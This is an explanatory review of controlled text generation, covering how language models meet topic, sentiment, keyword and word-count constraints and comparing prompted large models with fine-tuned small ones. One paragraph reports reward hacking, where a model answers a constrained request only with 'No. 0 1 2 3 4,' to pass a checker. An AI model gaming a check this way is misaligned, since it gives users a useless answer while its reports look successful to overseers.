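# Loose and Exact Constraints on What Language Models Write

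## What it means to control generated text

Controlled text generation is the part of natural language processing that deals with making a language model write text with chosen properties, such as a positive tone, a given subject or a length of exactly eight words. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), requires the text to meet the stated condition while staying fluent, helpful and varied. A constraint is any such requirement on the output that can be stated separately from the task. In the instruction "Describe this hotel in exactly eight words", the task is to describe the hotel and the constraint is the length.

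Language models meet some constraints far more reliably than others. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared large models with small fine-tuned ones on ten benchmarks. The large models coped with constraints on sentiment and topic but struggled with exact word counts. The meaning of this result depends on what counts as a constraint and as meeting one.

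### How a model writes, and where one can intervene

A language model writes in tokens. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary: often a whole common word, otherwise a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes, from all the text so far, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. After "The hotel was", the token "clean" might get a probability of 0.1 and "purple" almost nothing. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

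P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model stops writing when it draws a special token that marks the end, or when it reaches a length limit. The formula does not fix the number of words in advance or reserve a place for a word that has to come later, so any such property has to come from the individual draws.

In controlled generation, the probability of each token depends on a condition C as well as the preceding tokens. Liang and colleagues write this probability as p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, C). The condition can enter through the prompt, further training, or the rule that picks each token.

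Prompting is the easiest way to control generated text. The user states the constraint in words, and because the prompt is part of the text so far, it affects every later probability without changing the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, such as "Write a sentence using the following keywords", which Sun and colleagues used. A few-shot prompt adds some worked examples, each an input with an acceptable output. For sentiment and topic, Sun and colleagues gave five examples per class, whereas Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, gave two in all. Prompting is the main way users control large general models, which are trained to follow instructions on any subject.

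Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes the probabilities. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on texts that have the desired property. The result is usually a specialised model, much smaller than general ones and good for one kind of controlled writing. In a newer variant, which uses reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program tests each, and training makes the passing answers more probable. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 this way raised its score on IFEval, a standard test of checkable instructions, from 82.4 to 92.2 percent.

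Such training makes failures less likely but never rules them out. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, the constraint that the word "bad" never appears. Fine-tuning a model on texts without the word makes it rarer, but it can still turn up because the function that produces the probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

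Changing how tokens are chosen closes that gap. In Kim and colleagues' example, the decoder removes "bad" from the candidates at every step and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, so the word can never appear. However, texts without "bad" no longer occur in the same proportions relative to each other as they would under the original model. Turning a model's probabilities into text is called decoding, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, separates it from both training and prompting. Constrained decoding changes how each next token is chosen so that the finished text meets the constraint. Many systems combine these approaches, and Lorandi and Belz put such hybrids in a separate class.

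### Checkers and success rates

To measure control, someone has to decide, text by text, whether the output meets the constraint. A checker is the program or classifier that decides. One can write it as a function V(y) that takes an output y and returns 1 if y meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. For "exactly eight words", V counts the words and compares the count with eight. If a model writes n outputs under the constraint, then

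success rate = (V(y₁) + … + V(yₙ)) / n

When the constraint is an exact length, the same quantity goes by the name of exact match.

When a prompt contains several requirements, an evaluation can count the requirements met or the outputs that meet all of them. Suppose a prompt requires five keywords and every output contains four of them. Keyword coverage, the share of the required words that appear, is 80 percent, but the share of outputs that contain all five is zero. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 kinds of instruction that a program can verify. GPT-4 followed 83.6 percent of the single instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9 percent of the prompts.

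Even a simple checker involves decisions. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model prints the sentence in bold, asterisks surround it, and a literal comparison fails a good answer. They therefore report a second, looser score, under which a response also passes if it would pass without its formatting marks, its first line or its last line. This score can pass some responses that break the instruction, such as an overlong answer that meets the limit only once its first line is removed.

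A more serious problem is that V covers only the constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that the recent model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered well until it was also told to include exactly five numbers. The model then responded only with "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check. A panel of three language models rated this response 2.00 out of 10, against 9.33 for the answer without the constraint. Training on the checker's verdict can make the problem worse. Across five model set-ups of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, such training raised average constraint satisfaction from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, while average answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. A comparison by success rate alone can therefore rank a system higher even though it has stopped answering the request.

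### Checkable and loose are different properties

Researchers commonly divide constraints into two groups, but they disagree about which constraints belong in each. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, call a constraint hard if simple code can verify it, as with length, format or keywords, and soft if checking it requires some understanding of meaning, as with style. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) and *IFDECORATOR* (2025) make the same distinction, and *IFDECORATOR* gives "exactly 100 words" as an example of the first kind and emotional tone as an example of the second. Liang and colleagues also classify both keyword inclusion and length as hard control. Sun and colleagues, however, group keywords with sentiment and topic as coarse signals, and they treat both paraphrasing and word counts as hard constraints.

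The disagreement comes from conflating two distinctions: whether a program can check the constraint or a classifier is needed, and what share of ordinary answers would meet it.

The reliability of a measured success rate depends on the kind of checker used. Peng and colleagues tested checkers on pairs of responses, one of which followed its instruction better than the other. When the worse response broke only length, format or keyword constraints, automatically written code picked the better one in 60.6 percent of pairs, and a reasoning model (one that writes intermediate working before its answer) did so in 31.5 percent. When the problem was style or content, the code picked correctly in 13.2 percent of pairs and the reasoning model in 48.1 percent. Classifiers built for a single attribute are much more accurate but still make mistakes. Lorandi and Belz tested three sentiment classifiers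 on Yelp reviews and measured accuracies of 85.7, 90.5 and 95.2 percent. The least accurate one misjudges about one text in seven, and those errors affect any success rate computed with it.

The share of ordinary answers that would pass is also an average of V, taken over texts written without the constraint. For sentiment and topic, the design of a test can determine this share. Lorandi and Belz request positive and negative texts equally often, and their classifiers put every text in one class or the other, so a system that ignored the request would score 50 percent. With their four topics, it would score 25 percent. An exact length is a tighter constraint. If a model's ordinary sentences were spread evenly from 5 to 30 words, one in 26 would have exactly eight words.

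Paraphrasing into a given structure is an even tighter constraint. In Sun and colleagues' version, the model receives a source sentence and an exemplar, a second sentence whose structure it must copy. Software parses the output into a tree of phrases, keeps the top levels, and counts the edits needed to turn this tree into the exemplar's, with zero as a match. When ChatGPT paraphrased with no structure requested, its sentences were on average 1.5 edits from the exemplar on one dataset and 1.8 on the other. The output must also keep the meaning of the source, which almost no text does by chance. Sun and colleagues scored meaning by word overlap with a reference paraphrase, but this measure marks down faithful paraphrases that use different words, so assessing meaning properly still requires a judge.

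Requiring a single keyword is the awkward case. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) measured how often particular words appeared in unconstrained text from GPT-2, an early language model. "US" appeared in 7 texts per 1,000 and "Paris" in 5 per 10,000. Kim and colleagues found "amazing" in about one of every 435 short texts from another small model. By these figures, requiring a keyword looks like a tighter constraint than requiring a word count.

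A required word usually belongs to the subject of the request, so it is more likely to appear in an ordinary answer than in free text on no particular subject. "Paris", for example, is common in texts about France. Khalifa and colleagues defined some topics by word lists, and counted a text as "kitchen" if it contained at least one word from the kitchen list. A keyword can also appear anywhere, which leaves nearly everything else about the text open. Kim and colleagues built a crude sampler that generated 29 tokens freely and, if "amazing" had not yet appeared, inserted it as the thirtieth. The result may read badly, but it always contains the word. A sentence that should have eight words and already has nine cannot be fixed by a late insertion like this.

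| Constraint | What checks it | Share of ordinary answers that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | A classifier | Around half, in a balanced two-way test |
| A topic | A classifier | Around a quarter, in a balanced four-way test |
| One required keyword | A program | Large when the word belongs to the subject; well under 1 percent in free text |
| Exactly eight words | A program | A few percent |
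| A paraphrase with a given structure | A parser for the structure, a judge for the meaning | Close to none |

How restrictive a constraint is can depend on the task. Kim and colleagues gave a model stories with gloomy openings and required a last sentence that a classifier scored above 0.98 for positivity. Only one in 200 ordinary continuations passed. Topics also differ in how often they appear without control. Khalifa and colleagues found that 19.5 percent of biographies generated by a GPT-2 model were about sport and 1.5 percent were about science.

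A coarse constraint is one that many ordinary answers would meet. A hard constraint is one that a text either meets or misses, and that few ordinary answers would meet by chance. Requiring a keyword from the subject at hand is therefore a coarse constraint, although a program can check it, and the structured paraphrase is a hard one, although a program can check only part of it. Whether a program can check a constraint is not enough alone to judge how difficult it is to meet. In Pyatkin and colleagues' tests, Tülu 3 before its extra training met 94.2 percent of one group of formatting constraints but 7.0 percent of a group that required manipulating words, although short programs can verify both.

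### Control before 2023

Before models that follow written instructions became common, controlling generated text usually meant building a system for that purpose. CTRL, a language model from 2019, was trained from scratch on sources such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and Amazon reviews, with a control code at the start of each text. A code might give a text's subject or a review's star rating, and a user who supplied the same code got text of that kind. Codes can also affect attributes that their designers did not mean to control. Liang and colleagues describe training data in which positive texts tend to be about science and negative ones about finance, so a sentiment code also partly controls the subject.

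PPLM steered a language model with a separate classifier, without changing the model itself. At each step it calculated how the next-token probabilities would have to change to raise the classifier's score for the wanted attribute, and moved them in that direction. GeDi and DExperts raised the probability of tokens typical of the wanted attribute and lowered that of tokens typical of its opposite. CBART handled keywords by inserting and replacing words until the sentence contained the required ones. Most of these systems handled one or two kinds of constraint, and several used versions of GPT-2.

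A large general model accepts any constraint that a user can put into words, with no training for it. Sun and colleagues tested whether it also meets the constraint as well as a small specialised model does, and their result raises two questions. The first is whether the gap between coarse and hard constraints is real. It could partly reflect differences between the checkers, or weaknesses peculiar to the models of 2023. The second is whether small models do better on hard constraints. A large model can fail at exact counts without a small one doing any better, and a small one that succeeds may have been trained on that constraint. Such training matters for large models too. In 2025 Pyatkin and colleagues found that leading models scored above 80 percent on the familiar instructions of IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed below 50 percent on a new set that programs could check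 just as easily.

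## The 2023 comparison of language models with small fine-tuned models

By 2023 researchers had found that ChatGPT translated at a commercial standard and wrote summaries that annotators preferred to those of the best earlier systems. Few had studied how well it followed constraints. Sun and colleagues presented their comparison at the EMNLP conference in Singapore that December. They summarized the results as a spectrum of five tasks, ordered from those the large models did well to those they did poorly.

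| Task, from good to poor | What the prompt fixes | Benchmarks | What the large models had to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content control | A topic, a sentiment or keywords | M2D2, Amazon Review, CommonGen | Fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5; Diffusion-LM |
| Story continuation | The opening | ROCStories, Writing Prompts | GPT-2-XL without fine-tuning |
| Rationales for quiz answers | The correct answer | CoS-E, ECQA | Rationales by human crowdworkers |
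| Numerical planning | A count, the opening and the ending | Numerical Planning Benchmark | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
| Paraphrasing | The meaning and the sentence structure | ParaNMT-small, QQPPos | AESOP, a fine-tuned model |

Only the content control, numerical planning and paraphrasing tasks compared large general models with small specialised ones. Stories were compared with those of an older model that had no extra training, and rationales with those written by people. The large and small models were also not always far apart in size. Apart from ChatGPT, the large models were LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon, each with 7 billion parameters, while the fine-tuned T5 had 3 billion. AESOP had only 140 million, and it scored better than ChatGPT on every measure of paraphrasing.

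### Topic, sentiment and keywords

The language models did best on coarse constraints. To control the topic, Sun and colleagues asked for a sentence about one of ten subject areas, such as health, history or technology. To control sentiment, they asked for an Amazon review of "a random thing" with a stated rating from one to five stars. The keyword prompts listed three to five words that a sentence had to use. If the test requested each topic and each rating equally often, chance would give 10 percent on topic and 20 percent on sentiment.

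Each large model ran zero-shot and then few-shot with five examples per class. That number followed Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), who had tried one, two, five and ten in *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* and found five a reasonable compromise between performance and cost. In the results below, the topic and sentiment columns give success rates and the last column gives keyword coverage, all in percent.

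| Model | Topic | Sentiment | Keyword coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM | 68.9 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 63.4 | 76.5 | 88.9 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 67.3 | 83.9 | 94.8 |
| LLaMA, zero-shot | 45.3 | 58.4 | 83.5 |
| LLaMA, few-shot | 63.5 | 85.1 | 93.0 |
| Alpaca, zero-shot | 58.9 | 78.4 | 91.2 |
| Alpaca, few-shot | 65.2 | 86.9 | 94.8 |
| Vicuna, zero-shot | 61.0 | 80.5 | 91.6 |
| Vicuna, few-shot | 65.8 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
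| Falcon, zero-shot | 61.9 | 81.0 | 92.1 |
| Falcon, few-shot | 66.0 | 87.7 | 94.2 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 66.4 | 84.5 | 97.3 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 88.4 | 90.3 | 98.1 |

ChatGPT with examples had the highest figure in every column. Without examples (zero-shot), it had a clear lead only on keywords, by 4.1 points over Diffusion-LM, a small specialised model, and 2.5 over T5. It led each of them by less than one point on sentiment and came in behind both on topic. These figures do not support Sun and colleagues' claim that zero-shot ChatGPT outperformed Diffusion-LM "by a large margin".

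On topic, all four 7-billion-parameter models stayed below T5 even with examples. Adding examples raised all four above T5 on sentiment, by 1.2 to 3.8 points, and the best of them matched T5 on keywords. So the evidence that large models match small ones on coarse constraints is reasonably broad for sentiment and keywords, but for topic it comes from only one model under one kind of prompt.

Examples also closed most of the gap between LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with that training. Alpaca's lead on sentiment fell from 20 points zero-shot to 1.8 few-shot. Sun and colleagues infer that instruction training mostly adapts a model to the way people phrase requests and adds little to its abilities.

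ChatGPT's gain of 22 points on topic is harder to interpret because of how the texts were checked. A GPT-3.5 model, also from OpenAI, sorted each text into a topic after seeing five examples of each, and a text passed only if that topic matched the one in the prompt. Some of the ten topics overlap, so a sentence about a new vaccine could reasonably fall under health, science or technology. The examples given to ChatGPT may therefore have taught it where this benchmark draws the line between science and technology, as well as how to stay on topic. These effects can't be separated from the scores alone, and Sun and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy.

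Zhou and colleagues, whose prompting the 2023 comparison followed, had instead trained a dedicated classifier to judge content. Dedicated classifiers can also be unreliable. When Lorandi and Belz ran three of them on the same outputs of one system, GeDi, they got success rates on sentiment of 95, 97.6 and 81 percent. That spread is wider than any gap between ChatGPT and a small model in the sentiment column above.

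Keywords need no classifier, but keyword coverage only narrows down the share of outputs that contain every required word. If each prompt requires k words and coverage is c, that share S must satisfy

1 − k(1 − c) ≤ S ≤ c

The lower limit applies if every missing word falls in a different output, and the upper limit applies if the missing words all fall in the same few outputs. With four keywords, ChatGPT's zero-shot coverage of 97.3 percent means that between 89 and 97 percent of its sentences could contain all four. For T5, with coverage of 94.8 percent, the range is 79 to 95 percent. ChatGPT's 2.5-point lead in the table could therefore reflect a much larger lead in usable sentences, or no lead at all.

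### Stories and rationales

A story's opening is hardly a constraint in the sense used here, since almost any continuation satisfies it. Sun and colleagues gave each model the first sentence of a five-sentence story from ROCStories, or the first 32 tokens of a text from Writing Prompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to one another's ideas. They then measured how much the continuation repeated itself and how closely it stayed with the opening. To score this closeness, which they call coherence, they used another model to convert the opening and the continuation into vectors and took the cosine of the angle between them.

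On ROCStories, ChatGPT scored 0.52 for coherence. GPT-2-XL scored between 0.32 and 0.34 with four decoding methods and 0.47 with a fifth, Look-back. On Writing Prompts, GPT-2-XL with Look-back matched ChatGPT at 0.52 and scored higher than Vicuna, at 0.49. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe both chatbots as more coherent than GPT-2-XL on both datasets. Look-back and ChatGPT also had nearly equal combined scores for avoiding repetition on Writing Prompts, at 0.91 and 0.92.

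The human stories show the main problem with these measures. On Writing Prompts they scored 0.31 for coherence, level with or below nearly every system, and 0.80 for avoiding repetition, where only Falcon did worse. A good story moves away from its opening, which lowers its cosine similarity. These scores can show that ChatGPT avoids the loops and abrupt changes of subject that older models fell into, but they are poor evidence that it writes better stories. The prompts also asked for at most four very short sentences, or at most 256 words. Sun and colleagues did not score whether the models kept to these limits, although this can be checked.

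For rationales, the model received a multiple-choice question with its correct answer and had to explain why the answer was right. To measure whether an explanation was useful, Sun and colleagues passed it to a separate model, FlanT5-XXL, which then answered the question:

usefulness = accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it

FlanT5-XXL answered 87 percent of the questions correctly without rationales. It reached 92 percent with human rationales from the CoS-E dataset and 99 percent with those from ECQA, a later and more careful version of the dataset. With ChatGPT's rationales, it reached 98 percent.

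Much of this help arises because most of the human rationales state the correct answer, so FlanT5-XXL can copy it without following the explanation. Sun and colleagues therefore tested a second prompt that told the large models not to mention the answer. Accuracy with ChatGPT's rationales then fell to 93 percent, still six points above the unaided score. With the other four models, it fell below the unaided score, to 86 percent with Alpaca, 79 with LLaMA, 74 with Vicuna and 65 with Falcon. Explanations from these four misled FlanT5-XXL more often than they helped it, so the finding that large models write rationales at a human level holds only for ChatGPT. A program could check the constraint against mentioning the answer, but Sun and colleagues do not report how often the models obeyed it.

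### The Numerical Planning Benchmark

Sun and colleagues built the Numerical Planning Benchmark (NPB) because none of the benchmarks they took from earlier work tested counting. They had poets in mind, since a line of a sonnet needs ten or eleven syllables and rhyming requires control over the last word. In NPB, a model must write an exact number of words, syllables, sentences or paragraphs between a given beginning and a given ending.

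The word-count version used sentences drawn at random from collections of romance novels and Reddit short stories. The last word of each sentence became the required ending, and its first few words became the opening, whose length depended on how many words the model had to add. The original sentence should therefore be one correct answer, so every item should be solvable. The prompt contained an instruction to complete the sentence "using exactly N additional words", with the required last word included in the count, then a reminder that the sentence must end with that word, and finally the opening for the model to continue.

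One worked example from Sun and colleagues gives the opening "This is a story about a young girl's", the last word "town" and a target of five words. The continuation "redemption in a small town" meets both requirements. The few-shot prompt included three such examples, each with a note explaining why the count was right. The targets ran from 2 to 10 words, with 100 sentences for each, so every model was tested on 900 items. Sun and colleagues compared the language models with a version of GPT-2-large that they had fine-tuned.

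| Model | Exact match on the count (%) | Correct last word (%) | Both (%) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 64 | 86 | 60 | 1.62 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 41 | 74 | 36 | 3.64 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 37 | 78 | 34 | 4.95 |
| Alpaca, zero-shot | 17 | 31 | 9 | 9.19 |
| Alpaca, few-shot | 14 | 34 | 7 | 9.76 |
| Vicuna, zero-shot | 8 | 9 | 3 | 27.68 |
| Vicuna, few-shot | 13 | 30 | 4 | 13.43 |
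| Falcon, zero-shot | 13 | 42 | 8 | 11.60 |
| Falcon, few-shot | 11 | 34 | 3 | 13.72 |

A simple calculation gives the floor for the first column. Suppose a model pays no attention to the target, so that the length L of its continuation has nothing to do with N. Since the nine targets are equally frequent, its expected exact match is

(P(L = 2) + P(L = 3) + … + P(L = 10)) / 9 ≤ 1/9

or at most about 11 percent. Vicuna and Falcon scored between 8 and 13 percent, so there is little sign that the number in the prompt affected what they wrote. Alpaca did slightly better. Sun and colleagues judged it incapable of the task, and that seems fair for all three.

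ChatGPT clearly responded to the requested number but trailed GPT-2 by 23 points. With 900 items per model, that gap is far too large to be sampling noise. GPT-2 also had the lower mean squared error, which is the average of the squared difference between the words written and the words requested. This is mostly because it missed less often. Dividing each model's error by its share of misses gives a typical miss of about 2.1 words for GPT-2 and 2.5 for ChatGPT.

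The average of 41 percent combines very different results at different lengths. ChatGPT's exact match was above roughly 60 percent at five words and dropped to about 40 percent at six, whether or not the prompt also fixed the last word. Longer targets were generally harder, but across repeated runs ChatGPT did worse at three words than that trend would predict. When it failed, it wrote too few words. Giving it the last word raised its exact match only for targets of two and three words. Sun and colleagues report these patterns without explaining them and ask other researchers to investigate.

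Examples had helped every model with topic and sentiment, but they did not consistently help with word count. ChatGPT lost four points, Alpaca three and Falcon two, while Vicuna gained five from a very low start. On 900 items, a loss of four points is close to what chance could produce. However, ChatGPT also scored lower with examples on syllables (from 37 to 30 percent), sentences (38 to 36) and paragraphs (69 to 57), so the direction of the effect is credible even if its size on words is not. Three examples can cover at most three of the nine targets, and Sun and colleagues found that the models imitated the length of the examples and tended to go wrong when the requested number was not among them.

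They also checked whether the method of choosing tokens explained the large models' weaker results. The main results used random sampling at a temperature of 0.3, which favours the more probable tokens. Raising the temperature to 0.7 and then 1.0 lowered the success rate. Always taking the most probable token, or searching among eight candidate continuations at once, produced plain and repetitive text. None of these settings brought a large model up to the level of fine-tuned GPT-2.

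### Syllables, sentences and paragraphs

When length was counted in syllables, ChatGPT matched the requested length exactly 37 percent of the time and Alpaca 15 percent. Sun and colleagues compare ChatGPT's figure with a success rate of "close to 90%" for a fine-tuned GPT-2-large on what they describe as the same task. That rate comes from *Unsupervised Melody-to-Lyric Generation* (Tian, Narayan-Chen and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that writes words to fit a tune. The tasks are similar but not identical. The lyric model received keywords and a syllable count for each line, with no fixed last word, and its test lines came from the same collection of songs as its training data.

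The lyric model reached about 90 percent only after Tian and colleagues added two exercises to its training. When trained only to write lines with a requested number of syllables, GPT-2-large succeeded on about 20 percent of 672 test lines with random sampling, and on 23 percent when it always chose the most probable token. In the first added exercise, the model read a line and gave its number of syllables. In the second, it wrote the line with a running total after each word, as in "Moon (1) river (3) wider (5)". Training on all three tasks together raised the success rate to 89 percent with sampling and 94 percent without, while two smaller mixtures of tasks gave rates between 45 and 55 percent. A further exercise, converting words to their pronunciation, brought no improvement.

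Fine-tuning a small model on examples of the desired output was not enough to control syllable counts. Without the counting exercises, the lyric model succeeded less often than ChatGPT, which reached 37 percent on a different test without special training.

The figures for larger units are less dependable. Sun and colleagues write that ChatGPT is best at counting sentences, yet their results show an exact match of 38 percent for sentences and 69 percent for paragraphs. They may have meant the size of the errors, since the mean squared error was lowest for sentences, at 1.69. The paragraph results also contain a mistake. When given examples, ChatGPT reportedly produced the required ending in 17 percent of cases, and both the ending and the right count in 34 percent, which is impossible because every output with both also has the required ending. The ending in the paragraph task was a whole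 sentence, and Sun and colleagues accepted an output if more than two thirds of its tokens matched. Alpaca failed the paragraph task altogether.

### Rank against a rival and reliability

A place on the spectrum describes how a large model compares with its rival, and the rivals were not equally good. Zero-shot ChatGPT, at the favourable end, wrote on the requested topic 66.4 percent of the time. Fine-tuned GPT-2, the better model at the unfavourable end, wrote the requested number of words only 64 percent of the time. The odds of succeeding by chance are also similar, about one in ten for the topics and at most one in nine for the word counts. Some of ChatGPT's failures on topic are probably classifier errors, whereas word counts can be checked exactly.

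The tasks also have no common scale. Success rates, cosines, quiz accuracy and edits to a parse tree cannot be ranked together, and Sun and colleagues offer no formula for doing so. The ends of the spectrum can be contrasted without a formula, because ChatGPT with examples beat the specialised models at one end and lost to them at the other. The order of the middle tasks is a matter of judgement. Stories and rationales add little to an argument about small specialised models, because neither task included one.

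Size and training also vary together in the counting test. GPT-2 had been fine-tuned on this kind of completion, while ChatGPT had only the prompt, and no large model in the test had the same fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison with T0, a model of 11 billion parameters. They asked for texts whose length fell within a five-word range, which is easier than an exact count. T0 met 65 percent of these constraints without further training, 82 percent after training on other kinds of constraint but not on length, and 100 percent after training that included length. Together with the lyric experiments, this suggests that GPT-2 did better because it had been trained on the constraint, and its result gives no reason to think that being small helped.

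The wording of the prompt may matter nearly as much as the choice of model. Sun and colleagues say they worked hard on their prompts and that better ones might exist, but they report only one template for word counts. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer models the instruction "Answer using exactly N words" and found an average exact match of 54.9 percent. When they moved the number to the end of the sentence, keeping the same questions and checker, the average fell to 36.7 percent. This 18-point drop is close to the 23-point gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2. The original prompt may already have been a good one, so a better prompt would not necessarily have closed that gap. But ChatGPT's score of 41 percent comes from one phrasing, and its ability to count words may be somewhat higher or lower.

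Re-scoring the original outputs would settle some of these doubts, particularly those about the GPT-3.5 classifier. Sun and colleagues promised to release their inputs and outputs, but in October 2024 an open-source project index still listed only a short README for their code repository, with a note from December 2023 that the data would follow (Ecosyste.ms, *llm-controlgen*, 2023).

Sun and colleagues hoped that their spectrum would help people decide when to use a large model. Their one concrete suggestion was that, because ChatGPT writes good rationales, developers could feed these back to language models to improve their reasoning. They had no remedy for counting but proposed two directions for research. The first was to have the model reason in steps before answering, through the prompt or through training on worked solutions. They expected this to help without removing the underlying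 difficulty, which they attributed to writing one token after another without being able to revise earlier ones. The second was to combine language models with methods that do not write strictly from left to right, or to let a model plan a text in several steps and then revise it.

These results all describe models from 2023, before reasoning models became common. The scores for ChatGPT and the 7-billion-parameter models therefore don't show what a current model can do with a topic, a list of keywords or a word count. But later models were still weak at counting. Zhan and colleagues measured an average exact match of 49.5 percent across eleven of them on answers of 5 to 12 words.

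## Sentiment and topic control under one test protocol

Developers of controlled generation systems usually choose their own test data and use a single classifier to decide which texts succeed, so two published success rates can differ simply because the tests differ. Lorandi and Belz removed much of this variation by running twelve systems on the same openings and scoring them all with the same classifiers. The best prompted model came within two points of the best specialised system on sentiment but fell almost 29 points short on topic, even though Sun and colleagues had placed both attributes at the easy end of their spectrum for large models.

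### Twelve systems on shared openings

Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing, in September 2023 and filtered the results by fixed rules to keep their own preferences out of the selection. Of 380 papers, 110 presented a new method of control, and 44 of those dealt with sentiment, topic or keywords. Only ten came with both public code and a trained model, and two of these used topics that did not match the others. They added CTRL and PPLM to the remaining eight, because both often served as baselines in the selected papers, along with two large models controlled by prompts, Falcon 40B Instruct and LLaMA2 70B Chat.

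For most tasks, each system continued a given opening. The openings comprised 5,000 neutral ones from web pages, 1,571 from a story test, 625 image captions and other short sentences, and 35 prompts from the original PPLM paper. Each system continued every opening once for each requested value, such as positive or negative, and the test ran three times with different random seeds. The averages weight each collection by its size, so the web openings account for 69 percent of a score.

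Lorandi and Belz cleaned all outputs in the same way but kept each system's published settings. As a result, the maximum length was 20 tokens for some specialised systems and 100 for the prompted models. A longer text gives a system more opportunity both to show the requested attribute and to drift away from it.

### Why one classifier is not enough

Each score for sentiment or topic is the average of three classifiers' success rates. The three topic classifiers were almost equally accurate on AG News, a standard collection of news articles, at 93.8 to 94.8 percent, but they gave success rates of 65.9, 68.6 and 81.9 percent on the texts that PPLM generated. Accuracy on human-written news is evidently a poor guide to how a classifier will score a language model's output, so it would not have been a sound basis for choosing a single classifier. The choice of classifier also changes the ranking.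 PPLM scored slightly higher than Prior CTG, a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, with one classifier and 18 to 20 points lower with the other two.

Even first place on sentiment depends on the classifier. Prior CTG averaged 92.6 percent and GeDi 91.2, but two of the three classifiers scored GeDi higher. The third, which scored GeDi far lower, came from Prior CTG's developers. On Yelp reviews, that classifier recognised only 73 percent of the positive ones, and GeDi also scored lower on positive texts, so the low score may be due more to the classifier than to GeDi. When the three classifiers vote on each text, GeDi leads by 97.4 percent to 92.4. LLaMA2 comes fourth whether the scores are averaged or the classifiers vote.

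### What the prompted models could and could not control

The table gives success rates in percent. Chance is about 50 on sentiment, 25 on topic and 12.5 on both together. A dash means Lorandi and Belz did not test the system on that task.

| System | Method | Sentiment | Topic | Both at once | All four keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 92.6 | 84.3 | 53.9 | – |
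| DisCup | GPT-2 with a trained prompt | 91.5 | – | – | – |
| GeDi | Steered GPT-2 | 91.2 | 84.0 | – | – |
| PPLM | Steered GPT-2 | 73.8 | 72.1 | 51.9 | – |
| BOLT | Steered GPT-2 | 63.6 | – | – | 26.7 |
| CAT-PAW | Steered GPT-2 | 61.1 | 62.0 | – | – |
| DExperts | Steered GPT-2 | 50.4 | – | – | – |
| CTRL | Trained from scratch | – | 40.6 | – | – |
| Multi CTG | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | – | – | 12.5 | – |
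| CBART | Fine-tuned BART | – | – | – | 100 |
| LLaMA2 70B, zero-shot | Prompt | 90.7 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 27.6 |
| LLaMA2 70B, few-shot | Prompt | 82.1 | 51.1 | 39.3 | 17.7 |
| Falcon 40B, zero-shot | Prompt | 79.8 | 45.9 | 29.3 | 28.8 |
| Falcon 40B, few-shot | Prompt | 65.8 | 39.0 | 24.6 | 27.0 |

Lorandi and Belz's conclusion that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose models is too strong for sentiment, where zero-shot LLaMA2 beat four of the seven specialised systems and trailed the other three by less than two points. The conclusion fits topic better, although PPLM and CAT-PAW are poor evidence for it because they had controls for only one of the four topics, science and technology, where every system did best. The firm result is that Prior CTG and GeDi, which could handle all four topics, outperformed the prompted models.

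Two specialised systems scored at chance. DExperts reached 50.4 percent on sentiment, against 95.4 percent in its developers' own test on the same web openings. The re-test's appendix lists the setting that scales DExperts' steering as zero, so the steering may have been off. Multi CTG scored 50.1 percent on sentiment, 24.9 percent on topic and 12.5 percent on both, as one would expect from a system that never received the request. These two results probably reflect how the systems were set up and are weak evidence about the methods.

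Lorandi and Belz could compare their scores with published ones in eight cases, covering six systems. In five of the eight, the new score was lower than the one the developers had reported. Prior CTG fell from 99.7 to 91.6 on sentiment and from 97.8 to 89.7 on topic, and BOLT fell from 80.1 to 64.9 on sentiment, but CAT-PAW rose from 49.1 to 76.5 on topic. Six of the comparisons rest on the 35 PPLM prompts, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the published scores clearly did not predict the new ones well.

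The combined task reveals a weakness of the fine-tuned system that the separate tasks hide. By majority vote, Prior CTG's success on topic dropped from 82.7 percent to 64.9 once it also had to control sentiment. LLaMA2 barely changed, from 56.0 to 55.7. If LLaMA2's successes on sentiment and topic were independent of each other, its joint success rate would be

0.876 × 0.557 = 0.488

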